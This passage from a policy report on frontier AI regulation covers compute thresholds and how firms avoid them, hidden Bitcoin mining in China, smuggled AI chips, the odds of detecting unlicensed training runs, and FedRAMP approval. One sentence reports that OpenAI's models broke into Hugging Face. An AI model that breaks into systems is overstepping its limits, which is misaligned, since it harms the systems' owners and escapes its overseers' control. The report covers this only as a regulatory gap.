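None of these duties makes a developer wait for an official's answer. The EU's notice must include the estimated computation and how it was estimated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but the developer can keep training after sending it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the California approach as letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which the government can then check. The two laws therefore impose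 mostly recurring compliance costs and almost none of the delay that would be a frontier developer's main burden in getting a licence.

The EU can still act against a model once it is on the market. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose the fines in the table (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the duties on general-purpose models in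 place.

The system depends heavily on what companies disclose. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have closely studied how firms avoid a threshold in France, where a firm takes on several duties when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Firms were also more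 likely to stay the same size just below the threshold. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

To put a cost on the rules, Garicano and colleagues looked beyond the pile-up at 49. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which means that on logarithmic scales the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. In France the line breaks at 50 and resumes at about 59, parallel to the first part but lower. Garicano and colleagues attribute the drop to a hidden tax on labour, because a firm that pays more for each worker hires fewer. In their model,

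τ = T^(−(1−θ)/(β−1))

where τ is the cost of a worker with the rules divided by the cost without them, and T is the number of larger firms as a share of what the original line predicts. The steepness of the line, β, is about 1.8. The last term, θ, describes how output grows with the workforce. They set it at 0.8, so that doubling the staff raises output by 74%.

Their estimate for τ is 1.023, a 2.3% tax on labour, which corresponds to about 9% fewer firms at each size above the break. The estimate is sensitive to θ, and the tax would be 5.9% if θ were 0.5 and 0.7% if it were 0.9. The model also includes a fixed term that offsets part of the tax, so going from 49 to 50 workers costs a firm about 21% of one worker's annual pay.

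They estimate the loss for the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the tax. In the second case, nearly all the loss is the money and time that larger firms spend on complying, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because workers end up in firms of the wrong size. The calculation leaves out any benefits of the rules, such as fewer accidents.

However, much of the pile-up may come from firms under-reporting their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms below the threshold declared fewer workers than the records showed, and at 50 the share jumped to around 70%. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, those with 51 tended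 to leave out two, and so on.

Employers had good reason to do this. A wrong headcount on the tax form carried no penalty, while errors in the payroll declaration could bring heavy fines. The tax-form number was also often the only one a union could find when deciding where to demand a works council. The share of firms with a council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% once the *declared* workforce passed 49.

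Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and firms near the threshold had longer hours and more investment per worker, as if they were making do with fewer people. But a false headcount could produce the same pattern. If a firm with 51 workers declares 49, and a researcher divides the true hours by the declared number, hours per worker appear 4% higher, close to the 3.6% rise the study found.

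The payroll evidence is hard to explain without widespread misreporting. It makes the estimate of 3.4% of GDP look too high, because that estimate assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules. But it doesn't entirely refute the estimate. Garicano and colleagues got similar results for the tax from payroll data, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the spike.

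The French tax data could not distinguish firms that stayed small from firms that hid workers. The number of inspectors does not help answer this, because none of them checked the worker count on the tax form. The AI Office has many more staff per company it supervises, but they would need a second record, such as a data centre's logs, to verify a developer's compute total.

### Frontier models below the line

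In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). These figures look at first like the AI version of the 49-employee firm.

Avoidance is an unlikely explanation. French firms clustered at 49 employees, just below their threshold, whereas Kaplan wrote that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Anthropic also volunteered the information, which laboratories normally keep secret from competitors. Since June it has proposed that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and a company hiding below the threshold would be unlikely to do that. Sam McCandlish,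 an Anthropic co-founder, said in the article that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Better algorithms, which reach the same ability with fewer operations, explain the figures without any such intent. Vladimir Nesov gives a rough illustration in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. Another improvement of that size would reduce that to about 3 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold, even if the developer wasn't trying to avoid SB 53.

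Developers can also add ability without a large training run of their own. They can distil a stronger model, reuse parts of an existing one, or let the finished model work longer on each question, for instance by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works longer. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviews counts computation after training.

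A developer that did want to avoid the rules might try splitting its training into stages, with a first run below the line and the rest afterwards. The main laws anticipate this:

- **EU.** The total is cumulative. All further training by the original developer belongs to the same model, before or after release, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's computation, and its duties then cover only the modification.
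- **California.** The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. New York and Illinois follow California's wording.
- **Order 14110.** The definition gave a total but did not spell out how to treat later training.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 applies. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures also include reinforcement learning, so its models are not below the line because that stage was left out. Under the EU's one-third rule, a firm that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations can use up to 10²⁵ of its own without becoming a provider.

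Most frontier developers would also gain little by staying below 10²⁶. SB 53 requires a large company to have a safety framework once it has trained any frontier model, so keeping the next model below the threshold spares the company little more than the report on that model. The French firms that stayed at 49 workers would otherwise have had up to about 59, roughly 20% above the threshold of 50. If AI developers were willing to shrink by the same proportion, only those planning runs of up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ would cut back. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would have to cut its training compute by 80%, mainly to avoid a report on the model.

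It would be very hard to tell from public data whether anyone has trimmed a run in this way. Garicano and colleagues had around 200,000 manufacturing firms to count, while Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of only about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027. Most of the compute totals are outsiders' guesses. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ but now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶, which would make his earlier figure at least three times too high for those models. Even someone who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, would have to guess the numerical precision. Chips usually run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips run them 4.4 times as fast.

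Errors of a factor of three would hide any clustering just below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues simulated less accurate headcounts in the French data. With a typical error of about 65% (a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms), the break at 50 employees became almost impossible to see. A factor of three is more than twice as large on the logarithmic scale. The lack of visible clustering just below 10²⁶ is therefore no evidence that developers ignore the threshold.

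### Proposals for a better line

McCandlish argues that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone misses capable models, and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. 凤凰网 gives no training-compute total for the OpenAI models involved, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures. His general point holds without that case, because Anthropic's own models show that a law with this threshold can miss some frontier models.

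Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also favours a capability-based definition, though he considers training computation a workable proxy. A capability test would cover an efficient model that can find and exploit software flaws, and exempt a large but mediocre one.

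The difficulty is timing, because a developer can calculate a training run's planned operations in advance but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation as a first filter to decide which models to test, then using the test results to decide what precautions are necessary. This addresses the timing problem, but the filter still misses models below the threshold.

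Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, is available much earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan is interested in shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make the finished model much more capable.

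A rule could instead apply to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this because criteria based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly, and an agency that can revise them may still struggle to keep up. If the duties covered everything a large developer did, its efficient models would not escape them. But the French rule also tested company size, and firms avoided it by declaring 49 workers. Revenue is harder to misstate because auditors and tax authorities check it, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue so that a company cannot get below the threshold by splitting up. However, a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which could train a very dangerous model and stay below $500 million indefinitely.

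Legislators could also keep the compute threshold and revise it. The EU Act lets the Commission change the number without a new law, and lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California requires only an annual review, and the legislature would have to make any change. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a middle course, in which Congress sets a broad definition and an agency maintains a more detailed one.

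Regular updating does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant for a handful of exceptional systems. Anthropic's figures support lowering it. The company's proposal combines a threshold of 10²⁵ with a test of the developer's size, which would spare small firms but cover many unremarkable models from large ones. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress.

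## Hidden computing: Bitcoin mining in China and smuggled AI chips

A government can enforce a compute threshold or a training licence only if it can find the developers that ignore it. No country has yet licensed frontier training runs, so nobody knows how many developers would try to hide one. The closest evidence comes from China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining and the licences the United States has required since 2022 for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. A great deal of computing escaped both rules, though for reasons that mostly don't apply to a frontier training run.

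### Mining before and after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. In a process called mining, computers around the world guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. The owner of the first computer to find a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and receives new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the combined guessing speed of all these computers, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

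According to Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021), China's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share quadrupled to 16.8%. Much of the shift therefore came before China banned mining in June 2021. The government justified the ban as a way to protect financial stability and save energy, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

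These shares come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computers and split the rewards. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools tell the centre how much of their hashrate comes from each country. These pools hold between 32% and 38% of the world total, and the centre assumes that the rest has the same distribution. The sample leans towards pools that were formerly headquartered in China, so it may overstate Chinese mining. Miners can also misreport where they are. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany appeared to have a combined 9% of the world's hashrate. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, attributed this to misreporting because there was little or no sign of growing mining in either country.

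Misreporting matters most in the months after the ban. The pools recorded no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and suggests that many had kept mining without revealing that they were in China.

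The centre's figures allow a rough estimate of how much mining was hidden. Between August and September, the world's hashrate rose by 16 EH/s, from 121 to 137, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30. Reported mining in the rest of the world therefore fell by about 14 EH/s, even though miners abroad were expanding. The simplest explanation is that at least 14 of China's 30 EH/s were already in China in August but were attributed to other countries.

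The network's total hashrate provides a check, because researchers can estimate it without knowing where the machines are. It fell by 38% in June. The network had about 149 EH/s in January 2021, and if it had the same in April, China's 46% share came to 69 EH/s. If miners elsewhere carried on as before, about five sixths of Chinese capacity shut down in June and the remaining sixth, some 12 EH/s, kept running. That is close to the 14 EH/s from the other calculation.

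The ban worked at first, but by January 2022 China was back to 40 EH/s, nearly 60% of its level before the ban. The other 29 EH/s had moved abroad or closed. Hashrate outside China grew by about 67 EH/s over the same months, so machines moved from China can explain less than half of that growth, unless miners in China had also installed many new ones. Some miners who left China had to move again. Kazakhstan's share of global hashrate reached 18% in August 2021, but the country then had power cuts, raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines.

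The Cambridge map stops in January 2022, and the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) collected no data from China. Newer figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the service combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run. The last two rows of the table come from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The earlier rows come from the Cambridge centre.

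| Date | China's share | China (EH/s) | World (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – | – |
| April 2021 | 46% | about 69 | about 149 (assumed) |
| August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 188 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 1,030 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share higher in late 2025, at 15% to 20%. Even on the lowest figure, China's miners now have more hashrate than they did before the ban. They may not be running more machines, because new ones are far more efficient. Channels TV attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces.

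Philpot attributes an 8% fall in China's hashrate over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's price also halved, which made mining less profitable everywhere. In the latest quarter, hashrate fell by 4% in China and by 8% in the United States, where mining is legal, so enforcement was evidently not the main threat to Chinese miners then.

A ban gives people more reason to hide than a licence does, because a miner has no way to become legal. Mining can also continue under a ban even when officials are able to find it. Venezuela reaffirmed its own ban in May 2026 and its hashrate still rose by about 20% in a quarter, but the state runs most of the country's mines. Some Chinese officials may likewise know about local mines and tolerate them.

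### AI chips that reached China without a licence

The American chip rules are a true licensing system, because the Department of Commerce can approve or refuse an export. The department restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so buyers there have little to fear from their own government.

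Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure leaves out differences in memory and software. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China unlawfully by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

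Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports alleging that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounts these for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up for undiscovered cases. Its central estimate is 530,000, which assumes that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the total. This implies that Epoch treats about 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents as real arrivals. If investigators and journalists had found only 10% of the total, the same arrivals would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if they had found 80%, about 165,000.

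The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each, which gives a central figure of 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but they are not fully independent, since both rely on some of the same journalism.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It calculated that these chips made up 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

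Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the average in the largest criminal case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is below the low end of Epoch's range, but it covers only servers that went through Malaysia.

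In that case, the US Department of Justice indicted several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, of which $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, according to the indictment. In a much smaller case, 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global reached China, according to a plea deal. Epoch AI also lists alleged diversions of about 1,600 H100s by ALX Solutions and 400 older chips in a case involving Janford Realtor.

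The second-largest entry on Epoch's list is based on press reports. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, both unproven, make up almost 90% of the alleged total.

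People take the risk of smuggling because restricted chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Smuggling grew as the rules tightened, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch's central estimates, although part of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China unlawfully between April and July 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20. Demand on the unofficial market appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. This is some evidence that a legal route draws buyers away from an illegal one, but the test was short because China then restricted H20 imports itself.

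In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for chips up to that level case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit up to one million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS figure of 900,000 and expresses doubt that the department could enforce the rule's conditions. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so either number would exceed Epoch's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. Nobody has yet shown that the rule reduced smuggling. In September, C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified several ways in which restricted Nvidia chips were probably still reaching Chinese users.

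### What the smuggled chips could train

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips (10,000 × 289 ÷ 100). The table also includes GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations according to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

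| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Simultaneous runs with 290,000 | With 660,000 | With 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5,800 | 50 | 114 | 276 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10 | 23 | 55 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 11 |

Even the low estimate is therefore enough for several frontier training runs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But this assumes the chips are concentrated in a few places, and many went to separate buyers. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company with 300 would need 26 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Another seller described an order for 2,000 chips, which could match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about nine and a half months. Only the largest alleged smuggling operations moved enough chips for a current frontier training run.

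The smuggled stock also matters less each year. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, three times the central estimate for two years of smuggling. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030, which would take about 58 million H100-equivalents on the same assumptions as in the table.

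The smugglers had to hide a shipment from American officials, but their customers could then use the chips in a country where owning them was legal. A developer that trained without a licence in its own country would have to hide a working data centre from its own government for months, and none of the chip cases involved that. The cases do show the limits of a national licence, because an American regulator cannot inspect a data centre in China.

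### Why a training run is harder to hide than a mine

Bitcoin mining machines work independently, so a miner can run ten or ten thousand of them, and closing one site does not affect the others. In a frontier training run, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together on very fast connections. But training across many sites is becoming more practical, which makes it harder to detect.

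China's Bitcoin miners may be using over 70 times as much power as a frontier training run, despite a national ban on mining. The companies in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey used 7.3 gigawatts to produce 268 EH/s in 2024. At the same efficiency, China's 115 EH/s would take about 3.1 gigawatts, though newer machines would need less. A frontier run on 29,000 H100s needs only about 40 megawatts if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The training run is conspicuous because it draws all its power in one place. If the mines averaged one megawatt each, an inspector would have to find about 3,000 of them.

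Electricity use alone does not identify a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar on a power meter. Cloud companies' billing records are a better indication, and software can usually recognise AI training from them when the company cooperates. Nobody has tested these methods systematically against customers who try to defeat them, and the records do not cover a developer that owns its data centre.

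Belfield argues that governments can also monitor the supply of chips, because many stages of production depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each nuclear-related good that governments control has six to 59 manufacturers. But concentrated supply didn't prevent either of the failures described here. Three companies make over 99% of Bitcoin mining machines, and Nvidia made most of the smuggled AI chips. Having few suppliers helps a regulator only if someone tracks where the chips go after the first sale.

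An unlicensed frontier developer would depend on staff and customers more than an illegal bitcoin miner does. A few technicians can look after a mine, but a frontier developer needs many specialised staff, any of whom might report an unlicensed training run. The Bitcoin network also pays miners automatically, and a bitcoin from an illegal mine is worth as much as any other. To recover the cost of training, a developer has to offer its model to customers, who will ask where it came from. A developer that wants the model for its own research, or a government that wants it for its own purposes, would not need customers.

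### The odds of detection

The detection probability should be high for a commercial frontier developer. Suppose its electricity use, chip purchases, staff and customers each gave the regulator an even chance of discovering an unlicensed run. If the four chances were independent, the regulator would miss the run with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and detect it with a probability of about 94%. The real chances are unknown and would not be independent, but 94% is far above the 40% at which the developer in the first worked example decided to apply for a licence. Since the licence would also cost little compared with the training run, a large company would have little reason to take the risk.

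This holds only if the government collects the evidence. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States under Biden's former reporting rule all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A regulator could easily know that a company was training a frontier model without noticing that it had used three times the compute it declared. Detection can also come too late. The chips in the Supermicro case had reached China before prosecutors brought charges, and a developer could likewise finish a 100-day run before an investigation ended.

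Smaller developers are much more like the miners. A firm with only three employees might use eight H100s, which can perform 10²² operations in 36 days, plenty for adapting an open model. The chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, and no power company or chip supplier would find that unusual. If a licence covered such work, the chance of detecting an unlicensed developer would be nearer the 10% in the worked example, at which the developer stayed illegal.

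Better training methods will move more capable models into this range. The buyer of 2,000 chips, whose site would draw less than three megawatts, would need nine and a half months to match GPT-4's training today, but only a little over three with methods three times as efficient. A regulator is most likely to find such a developer when the developer looks for customers, which is how China's app stores catch chatbots that have not filed. The regulator loses that opportunity if the developer keeps the model to itself.

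## Approval procedures and unapproved AI at work

In AI, the people most like Lima's workshop owners are probably office workers who use a chatbot their employer has not approved. There are many of them, and an employee typing into a public website is much harder to notice than a training run. The US federal government is a good place to study approval procedures, because auditors have documented the main one an AI tool must pass before agencies can use it.

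### How a cloud service gets approved

The procedure is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a security review for cloud services, which a supplier runs on its own computers and customers reach over the internet. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created it in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) manages it. OMB requires agencies to use only approved cloud services, with an exception for private systems inside federal buildings. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, describes the route through a sponsoring agency:

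1. The supplier finds an agency willing to sponsor it, and both meet FedRAMP's staff.
2. The supplier completes a plan describing its security measures.
3. An independent assessor tests the service and writes a report.
4. The supplier lists the weaknesses found and says how it will deal with them.
5. The agency reviews the file, the supplier fixes any problems, and the agency authorises the service for its own use.
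6. FedRAMP's staff review the assessment, may ask for more fixes, and list the service as authorised.

Other agencies can then rely on the same assessment, though each still issues its own authorisation.

GAO's outline divides this route into 13 actions, or 17 with an optional trial assessment at the start. The larger numbers associated with FedRAMP are counts of controls, the security measures a service must have. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls for low-risk services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. Counting controls as steps would repeat the mistake that inflated de Soto's eleven permits to hundreds.

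In late 2024 a supplier that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025), or 2.5 to 3.8 times de Soto's 289 days. The programme's new managers had a reason to make the old system look bad, but the backlog supports their estimate. A little over 350 services had passed in 13 years, and nearly 90 were waiting, while the programme planned to finish 50 in the coming year.

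Approved suppliers had to wait for another review whenever they made a significant change. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that these reviews took four to 12 months. If an AI company released a better model every six months, its government customers could be one or two models behind.

Eight suppliers gave GAO estimates of what they had spent on approval between 2020 and 2022, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates are not quite comparable, because one supplier counted only the $367,000 it paid its assessor, while a small business included staff, contractors and new infrastructure in its $3 million. Sponsoring agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 on each service. For the small AI firm assumed earlier, which spends $20,000 a month, even the cheapest of these approvals would cost as much as 15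 months of operation.

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that two companies sponsored by the Department of Transportation withdrew partway through the approval process. An approved supplier to the housing department dropped its authorisation because keeping it cost more than the business was worth, so a cheaper application would not have helped. Of the 24 agencies GAO interviewed, 15 had difficulty getting approved services, and 11 of those could not buy a service or had to delay the purchase significantly. NASA officials said that the approved services made up less than 1% of those on the commercial market.

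### The faster route

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which does not require a sponsor. Suppliers used to describe their security in long written documents. Under 20x they provide measurements of how well that security works, and the goal is for software to check at least 80% of the requirements.

The first pilot received 26 submissions and had produced 12 approvals by the end of September 2025, according to FedRAMP's timeline. The largest group of applicants sold software for managing risk and compliance (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*). A government shutdown delayed the start of a second pilot, for moderate-risk services. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, and the first approvals came on March 6, 2026 (FedRAMP 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) then opened the route to all suppliers from August and set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old system.

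FedRAMP began prioritizing AI tools in August 2025. To qualify, a chatbot had to be suitable for routine use by federal workers, keep customers' data separate, and have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The supplier also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list on September 2, and OpenAI planned to finish by early November. FedRAMP's public listing gives January 9, 2026 as the approval date, 129 days after the product was added to the list. The government shutdown accounted for about six weeks of that time. Even with that interruption, approval took less than half as long as registering de Soto's workshop.

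*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) gives the results up to November 3, 2026. FedRAMP now calls its approvals "certifications" and sorts them into classes.

| Class | Nearest old level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New entry level | 7 | – |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | about 14 |
| D | High | 0 | 0 |

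The only full Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity. Applications for that class opened on August 31 and FedRAMP announced the result on November 2, so the formal review took at most nine weeks, not counting preparation. Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification, and ChatGPT has a Class C pilot certification. Nearly 100 more products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process.

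So far, 20x accounts for only a small part of the improvement. FedRAMP approved 144 services in the year to September 2025, up from an average of about 27 a year, and 131 of the 144 came through the old route. The programme had moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and cut its final review, the last of six stages, to under 30 days. FedRAMP's board had also told reviewers to make sure agencies knew the risks instead of trying to eliminate every risk, so part of the speed came from a less demanding review.

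The slow procedure had not guaranteed security either. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, report that reviewers could not vouch for a large Microsoft cloud product because the company had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway.

FedRAMP has also begun letting approved suppliers make significant changes after notifying their customers, without waiting for permission. This replaces licensing with registration for updates, much as Lima's reform let low-risk shops open before an inspection. It could matter more to an AI company than a faster first approval, because AI companies change their models so often.

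### Agencies that used unapproved services

Some agencies used cloud services without waiting for approval. In December 2019 GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* reported that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP. One was using 90 unapproved cloud services, and the other 14 were using a total of 157. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were using unapproved services in the last three months of 2022, and 14 said they were not.

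The drop from 15 agencies to nine may not be real. The first figure comes from GAO's survey of the agencies, while the second comes from agencies' reports to OMB, which had not made sure the reports were complete. Treasury and Veterans Affairs are not among the nine, although both told GAO they had used unapproved services. If the drop was real, faster approval cannot explain it, because FedRAMP was still slow in 2022. But the number of authorisations in use across the 24 agencies had risen from 926 to 1,478 by April 2023, so agencies may have had less need to use unapproved services.

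Slow approval was only one reason agencies used unapproved services. Officials told GAO that some of these services met an agency's special needs and that others were older than FedRAMP itself. Enforcement was also weak. Four years after auditors had recommended that OMB monitor compliance, GAO found that it still wasn't doing so adequately. In 2026 some agencies told GAO that they accepted the risk of using an unapproved service because there was a shortage of approved ones.

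### Employees who use unapproved tools

An agency that uses an unapproved chatbot departs from a government-wide policy, and an employee who uses one breaks a workplace rule. Neither is informal in the sense used for Lima's workshops, because no law requires a licence to offer or use the chatbot. The supplier can sell the same product to private customers, and the employee can use it at home. The employer decides the punishment, perhaps a warning or dismissal, whereas an unlicensed business faces fines or closure by the state. Some uses, such as uploading confidential patient records, can be illegal for other reasons.

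An employee who uses an unapproved AI tool has incentives similar to those of an unlicensed workshop owner. The tool saves time immediately, approval may be years away, and the employee is unlikely to be caught. But the employee can't apply for approval, as the workshop owner could for a licence, and has to wait for the supplier and the agency to finish. Making the application easier helps the employee only if a supplier then applies and the employer buys the product.

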